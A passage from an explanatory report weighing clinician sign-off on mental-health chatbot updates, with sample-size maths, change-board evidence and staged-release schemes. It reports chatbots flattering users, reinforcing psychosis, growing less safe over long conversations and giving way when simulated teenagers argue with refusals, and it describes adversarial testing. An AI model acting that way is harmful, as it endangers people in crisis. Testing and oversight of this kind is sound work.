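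Graders also miss some of the worst replies. The four graders that Bentley and colleagues tested found 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians had judged, by consensus, to be potentially very harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at identifying explicit material such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Mental health replies are often closer to advice than to explicit material, and a bad one may be polite and well written.

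A grader that works for one chatbot may be less reliable for another. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus (alpha) was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 30 conversations with each chatbot, and GPT-4o may have graded replies in its own style more reliably. Still, a developer should have clinicians recheck the grader when an update changes how the chatbot writes.

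### Faults that take time to appear

Reviewers who read only single replies will miss chatbots that become less safe as a conversation goes on. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges between vulnerable users and nine chatbots. Replies became more concerning as the conversations continued, most steeply when the user had signs of mania or psychosis. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were also safer on average. Finding the point where a conversation becomes unsafe is therefore worthwhile, even though clinicians find it hard to agree on where that point is.

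DistressBench also includes 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which testers tried to provoke failures. Eighteen contained at least one violation, fifteen contained flattery or excessive agreement, and ten contained replies that reinforced psychosis. Because the testers used one fairly small model and deliberately sought failures, these figures do not show how often ordinary users encounter them.

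What reviewers detect also depends on how they behave. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots were more likely to diagnose a mental health problem, advise on medication or help with substance misuse if the simulated teenager argued with a refusal. Among chatbots given no special instructions about teenagers, failures rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points. A clinician who accepts the first refusal would miss these failures, so a reviewer needs to argue, beg and change the subject as a real teenager might.

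Even 40 exchanges are few compared with months of daily use. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) uses software to screen real conversations for signs such as reassurance-seeking and uncritical agreement. Usage data could show that someone has asked for the same reassurance every night for weeks, even if each reply was harmless. A clinician would need the developer's help to see such patterns, and could find those caused by an update only after its release.

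### What users notice

People with experience of mental illness can find faults that professionals overlook. Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder, revealed that the chatbot Tessa was giving weight-loss advice. Ordinary users complained that GPT-5.2 kept telling them to breathe, at a time when the model was getting near-perfect scores.

*Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks et al., 2025) argues that patients should rate conversations as well as help write the criteria. It quotes a patient who gets a lot out of chatbots, attributes this to knowing the language of therapy, and would not trust the same chatbots with the average person. A psychologist playing a patient may have the same advantage and phrase problems in the way the chatbot handles best. This is an opinion article by staff of Unmind, which sells a mental health chatbot, but the point is plausible.

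Simulated users have a similar weakness. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study rated the realism of the simulated users' writing at an average of 2.9 out of 5. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users with real conversations, but only from people who showed no signs of risk. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians checked the simulated messages, but no teenagers did.

Users are not always better judges, since many preferred the flattering update that OpenAI released in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. A paid reviewer who has recovered from psychosis might see through flattery that other users enjoy. None of these studies had clinicians and people with lived experience rate the same replies, so it is unclear how much their judgements would differ.

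### The missing trial

None of these studies tested whether updates are safer when a clinician has to approve them. They measured whether reviewers agreed, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong about what helps a patient. Most of the replies went to simulated users, so in those cases there were no patients to follow up.

A direct trial would randomly choose which updates need a clinician's approval and release the rest as usual. If 20% of ordinary updates had a serious fault and approval halved that rate, researchers would need about 400 updates for a good chance of detecting the difference. A company that released one update a month would take about 33 years to reach that number, so the trial would need many companies.

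A smaller experiment could at least measure what clinicians catch. A developer could deliberately make several versions of a chatbot worse, for instance by training one to flatter users and removing the crisis number from another, and mix them with sound versions. Clinicians, people with lived experience, engineers and automated graders would each decide which versions to block, without any patients using them. This would show how many faulty versions each group caught, how many sound ones it would have delayed, and whether clinicians did better than experienced testers with no clinical training.

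## Whether approval can keep pace with updates

Even a clinician who is good at spotting bad replies needs time to read them, and the developer may have another version ready before the clinician finishes. Whether sign-off is practical therefore depends partly on how often the chatbot changes and how many replies the clinician must read each time.

### How often ChatGPT changes

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) contain 132 entries from 1 May to 30 October 2026, or about five a week. Twenty describe OpenAI introducing, updating, rerouting or retiring a model, four concern safety, and the other 108 cover features, subscription plans and other products. Someone else might sort a few differently.

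Of the four safety entries, three are about account security and only one is about mental health. In May OpenAI began letting adults nominate a trusted contact. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises serious concern, ChatGPT may notify the contact and encourage them to check in.

About half of the 20 model entries were changes to models used for ordinary text or voice chats. That is one change every two and a half weeks. Most of the rest were retirements or involved models for images, dictation, programming and office work.

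A clinician could ignore most of the feature entries, such as the one about paying with MoMo in Vietnam, but might need to review others. In June, ChatGPT began automatically updating its memories of some users. In August, it got better at identifying people's local time, which could affect its answer to someone who writes at four in the morning.

The notes also omit the safety summaries that OpenAI described in May, although these affect how ChatGPT answers people at risk. The launch of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July appears only in OpenAI's separate list of model releases. For the update to that model on 6 August, the ChatGPT notes mention more reliable facts, more focused answers and a slider for thinking time. The Chinese version of OpenAI's longer announcement, *改进 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,并扩大免费用户的使用权限* (2026), adds that the model now offers a useful correction when simply agreeing would not help.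 That change could matter a great deal to someone with delusions, but a psychiatrist who relied on the release notes would not have known about it.

The true number of changes is therefore higher than 132, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the edits to prompts and filters that it never announces.

### How many replies a clinician would have to read

Suppose a clinician reads $n$ replies from a new version and finds no serious fault. If the true fault rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

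$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that serious faults occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies, the clinician needs to review about 30,000 replies and find no serious faults. At five minutes per reply, that takes 2,500 hours. Woebot's reviewers found no rule violations in a smaller sample of 2,207 generated replies, but the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 740.

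A large company could supply the 2,500 clinician hours needed for one update. Split among the 170 clinicians who worked on OpenAI's October 2025 update, that would have been about 15 hours each. Ten updates in six months would need 25,000 hours, or roughly 30 full-time clinicians. OpenAI could afford to employ that many, but a small app maker could not.

Even a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,200 serious faults a week if the roughly 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in 2025 each received ten replies. Getting through 30,000 replies without a rejection would also be hard, because a clinician who wrongly rejected one good reply in 1,000 would reject 30 of them. Someone would have to re-examine every rejection.

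It takes much less reading to find out whether the new version is worse than the old one. If bad replies rise from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$, the number needed from each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 9% to 12%, this becomes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0819 + 0.1056)}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}640$$

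One clinician who never made a mistake would need 273 hours in total to review both versions. The table also shows the case where each clinician independently misjudges 15% of replies, an error rate that would produce about as much disagreement as OpenAI found among its own clinicians.

| What the developer wants to know | Clinicians per reply | Replies | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are faults rarer than 1 in 10,000? (no mistakes) | 1 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
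| Are faults rarer than 1 in 10,000? (no mistakes) | 3 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Have bad replies risen from 9% to 12%? (no mistakes) | 1 | 3,280 | 273 |
| Have bad replies risen from 9% to 12%? (15% misjudged) | 1 | 12,350 | 1,030 |
| Have bad replies risen from 9% to 12%? (15% misjudged) | 3, by majority | 5,850 | 1,460 |

The majority view of three clinicians would be wrong about only 6% of replies, so the developer would need fewer than half as many replies as with one clinician each. But the three clinicians would still spend more hours in total. For comparing two versions, it is better to have more replies, each read by one clinician. A panel is more useful when a single reply might be bad enough to block the release.

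Large declines are easier to detect. In OpenAI's simulated self-harm conversations, the share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If clinicians made no mistakes and the replies were independent of one another, about 220 replies from each version would be enough to detect a rise that large. Reading both sets would take about 37 hours, which a small team could finish in a couple of days.

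Replies in the same conversation are not independent, though. A chatbot that has agreed with a delusion once is likely to do so again, so the tenth bad reply adds little information. Statisticians multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of replies per conversation and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. With 20 replies per conversation and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the multiplier is 6.7. Detecting the rise from 9% to 12% would then take about 1,100 conversations and 1,830 hours, even without mistakes. The developer could save time by testing short conversations, but would then miss the faults that take longest to appear.

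### What software research found about approval boards

Many companies make their engineers get permission from a change advisory board, a group outside the team, before changing important software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), part of a long-running series of surveys of people who build and run software, found that this heavyweight approval made delivery slower and less stable. In a passage quoted by Redgate, a software company, the researchers report no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. They did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, with a greater risk of failure.

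Larger batches would be a particular problem for chatbots. If clinicians met once a month to approve updates, developers would save up their changes for the meeting, and it would be harder to work out which one had caused a fault. HH, the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

The evidence is limited. Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey, of whom 38% worked in technology and 5% in healthcare or pharmaceuticals. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents rated statements on matters such as whether an external body had to approve changes before release, and estimated how many of their own changes had degraded the service and needed repair. Nobody assigned companies to have an approval board or not, so some may have created one because their software kept failing. DORA argues that adding approvals in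 response to failures makes matters worse, but this kind of survey cannot establish that on its own.

A later review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, found that boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and that at some firms the board had never rejected one, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). Major changes were also twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator suggested boards might be coordinating changes, like flight control, rather than checking them. Firms were confident that they could assess the risks, but Osborne Clarke, another law firm, thinks they probably overrated their own work.

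A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because engineers who know that someone will look may prepare more carefully and drop their worst ideas before the meeting. The review also found that firms with longer-established governance had more successful changes, as Regulation Tomorrow notes. According to the review, changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers in 2019 but 24% of the most severe ones, which is a good reason to check them somehow.

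These findings apply only partly to clinical harm. When a payment system fails, customers notice and the company repairs it, so the failure enters the statistics. If a chatbot becomes slightly worse at recognising suicidal people, the company may never record a failed change. HH would have counted as one because OpenAI withdrew it, but GG, the older and less sycophantic version that OpenAI restored, would not.

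The reviewers also differ. DORA warns that board members far removed from a change may not understand its effects. A psychologist may know less than the engineers about how a model works but more about how a frightened person will read its answer. The research is therefore weak evidence against using clinicians' knowledge, but stronger evidence against having a committee meet at the end of development to read a summary.

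DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. The clinical equivalent would be a psychologist who works with the developers and approves changes as they make them. This would be faster, and the psychologist would see more than a release note. But someone who works with the same team every day may find it harder to reject its changes.

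### The cost of delaying a safety fix

Delay does little harm if an update only improves ChatGPT's formatting. But if the update makes ChatGPT safer for suicidal people, everyone who talks to the old version during the review goes without the improvement.

Let $b$ be the harm that a fix would prevent each week, and $d$ the length of the review in weeks. The fix may itself contain a serious fault. Let $q$ be the chance that it has one and that the clinician would find it, $H$ the harm the fault would do each week, and $T$ how many weeks it would otherwise stay in use. Review before release then does more good than harm if

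$$q\,H\,T > b\,d$$

For example, suppose one fix in ten has a serious fault, clinicians catch half of these, and a faulty fix does as much harm each week as a good one prevents. Then $q$ is 0.05, and review is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise stay in use for more than 20 times as long as the review takes, which is 20 days for a one-day review and 20 weeks for a one-week review. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so even a one-day review would not have been worthwhile for an urgent fix with such an obvious fault. A less obvious fault can last for months. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that when a change is urgent, the speed of the review matters about as much as its accuracy.

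One solution is to let the developer release an emergency fix at once and have a clinician review it within, say, three days. If nobody approves it by then, the developer must remove it. Restoring a version that a clinician has approved should not need new approval. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have made its late-night edit to reduce flattery in April 2025, and a psychiatrist could have checked it the next day. The reviewer must check both whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything.

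Developers would be tempted to call ordinary updates emergencies. Publishing how many updates they released as emergencies, and how many of those the clinician later rejected, would discourage this. A quick normal process would also help, and DORA advises companies to make theirs fast and reliable enough to use for emergencies too.

### Sorting changes by risk

Four full-time clinicians have about 3,300 working hours in six months. If they divided that time equally among the 132 changes that OpenAI announced, each change would get 25 hours. That is far more than a new payment method needs, but in 25 hours a clinician can read only 150 replies from each version of a model, too few to reliably detect even a decline as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's on self-harm. If the clinicians instead spent 273 hours on each of the ten changes to models that answer people in ordinary chats, they would have 570 hours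 left for everything else.

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in change approval. On the technology news site TechInformed, Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device security consultancy, gives similar advice for mental health products. He recommends that companies classify each change by risk, assess its impact before release and rerun tests on known bad replies. He would also test conversations about self-harm, delusions, minors and medication.

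The main difficulty is deciding who assigns updates to risk tiers. OpenAI would probably have put HH in a low tier, and perhaps also its update of 28 May 2026, which it described as an improvement in "response style and quality". A developer that assigns the tiers decides in practice which changes the clinician can veto, and it has a strong incentive to choose the lower tier.

A rule could remove most of that discretion by assigning the top tier to any change to a model that talks to the public, whatever the developer says the change is for. For other changes, the developer could run the same test conversations before and after the change and move it to a higher tier if enough of the outcomes differ. The clinician should also be able to raise a change's tier and to inspect a random sample of the changes that the developer called minor. Inspecting ten a month at two hours each would take only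 20 hours.

### Automatic tests and staged release

Clinicians can save much more time by writing the test conversations and the criteria, then letting an automated grader mark the replies. A grader can mark 30,000 replies without tiring. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, clinicians would need to read about 300, which takes 25 hours instead of 2,500. If the grader caught only 80% of serious faults and clinicians found that every flagged reply was harmless, the developer could conclude only that the fault rate was below about 1.25 in 10,000:

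$$\frac{3}{0.8 \times 30{,}000} = 0.000125$$

This is a small loss of certainty for a hundredfold saving in hours. But the calculation assumes that the grader has a fair chance of catching every kind of fault. If nobody had written a criterion for flattery, the grader would miss it however many replies it marked. Clinicians should therefore spend some of the hours saved talking freely with the new version.

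The developer can then release the version to a small share of users first, and stop if it does badly. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a billion people used ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them still show indicators of suicidal planning or intent, a 1% release would include about 15,000 such users in a week. That is enough to detect a rise in badly handled conversations from 1% to 1.6%, which takes about 5,600 conversations with each version. OpenAI's ordinary trials are too small to detect such a rise.

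If the new version did have that fault, about 90 people in the 1% release would get a bad answer that the old version would have avoided, compared with about 9,000 people a week in a full release. Those 90 would still be people in crisis, and the company would have tested its product on them, probably without their knowledge. This is a good reason to finish the clinicians' tests first and to begin with fewer users.

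The company has to set the rule for stopping a release before the release begins, or it can explain away whatever it sees. The rule should depend on what the chatbot writes rather than on users' ratings, which favoured HH. It must also allow for repeated checks. If a company tested each day's new data with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks ($1 - 0.95^{14}$), so each daily test needs a stricter threshold.

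OpenAI already releases many features gradually, but the stages can be too short to learn from. On 7 October 2026 it began giving GPT-6 to paying users and planned to extend it to free users the next day. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, so a fault in Luna might not have appeared in the first stage. A useful first stage would use the same model as the second, involve randomly chosen users and last long enough for someone to examine the results, though even a month would be too short to reveal dependence that grows slowly.

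### Certification in stages

In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) go further and propose expanding a chatbot's use one group of patients at a time. They argue that a reply can suit most people and still harm someone who interprets it differently. If a user writes that a cartel is after them, advice to call the police or hide is reasonable for a person in real danger, but it could strengthen the delusion of someone with paranoid schizophrenia. Good average scores do not show that a chatbot is safe for that person.

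Their scheme, Dynamic Contextual Certification, has four phases. Clinicians first supervise the chatbot closely with low-risk patients, for instance while it supports CBT for mild anxiety, and record where it goes wrong. The developer then tries it with similar groups, such as people who have both depression and anxiety. Wider use follows only for the purposes and patients that earlier phases have covered. In the last phase, monitoring continues indefinitely, and a substantive model update or a new use leads to re-evaluation. A chatbot can lose its certification for one group and keep it for others.

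This would have helped with Tessa, because a certificate for its scripted exercises would not have covered generated answers. The scheme also makes it less likely that a clinician from the wrong specialism approves a change, because each group of patients gets its own evaluation.

Phased certification fits ChatGPT badly because people with every kind of illness already use it, so there is no low-risk group to start with. Garcia and colleagues also leave open what counts as a substantive update. If each of the ten changes in six months sent a chatbot back to the first phase, it would never reach the third. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that certification would have to grow into a large system of institutions, feedback and audits, and that it is unclear how to evaluate and correct a model once it has failed, but they leave both problems to later research.

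### Review that tapers

Utah is trying a simpler way to reduce supervision. Its pilot with the company Doctronic lets AI renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they are issued and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fortune (2026) instead gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each category of medication, followed by checks on 10% of later interactions. The difference matters because 250 patients in total might include very few who take antidepressants.

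The pilot has other safeguards. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on requests and physicians' decisions, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician. The AI cannot start new treatments or renew controlled drugs.

Physicians still had to authorise every request after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk.

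Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These results are encouraging for a first phase, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

If 250 cases passed without a serious error, that would show only that such errors affect fewer than about 1.2% of patients. If all 1,250 did, the limit would fall to 0.24%. This may be enough for a service that renews prescriptions a physician has already written, with a pharmacist as a further check, but it would be weak evidence for a chatbot that talks to suicidal people alone at night.

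A conversation also gives the reviewer much more to read than a decision to renew a drug. If 250 patients each received 27 replies in two weeks, as in Woebot's trial, clinicians would have 6,750 replies to read, or about 560 hours' work. They could do this once, but they would have to review another 250 patients' replies whenever the model changed. Otherwise, the new version would escape supervision because of the old version's good record. With a new model every two and a half weeks, the next version would arrive only days after the patients finished their two weeks with the last one.
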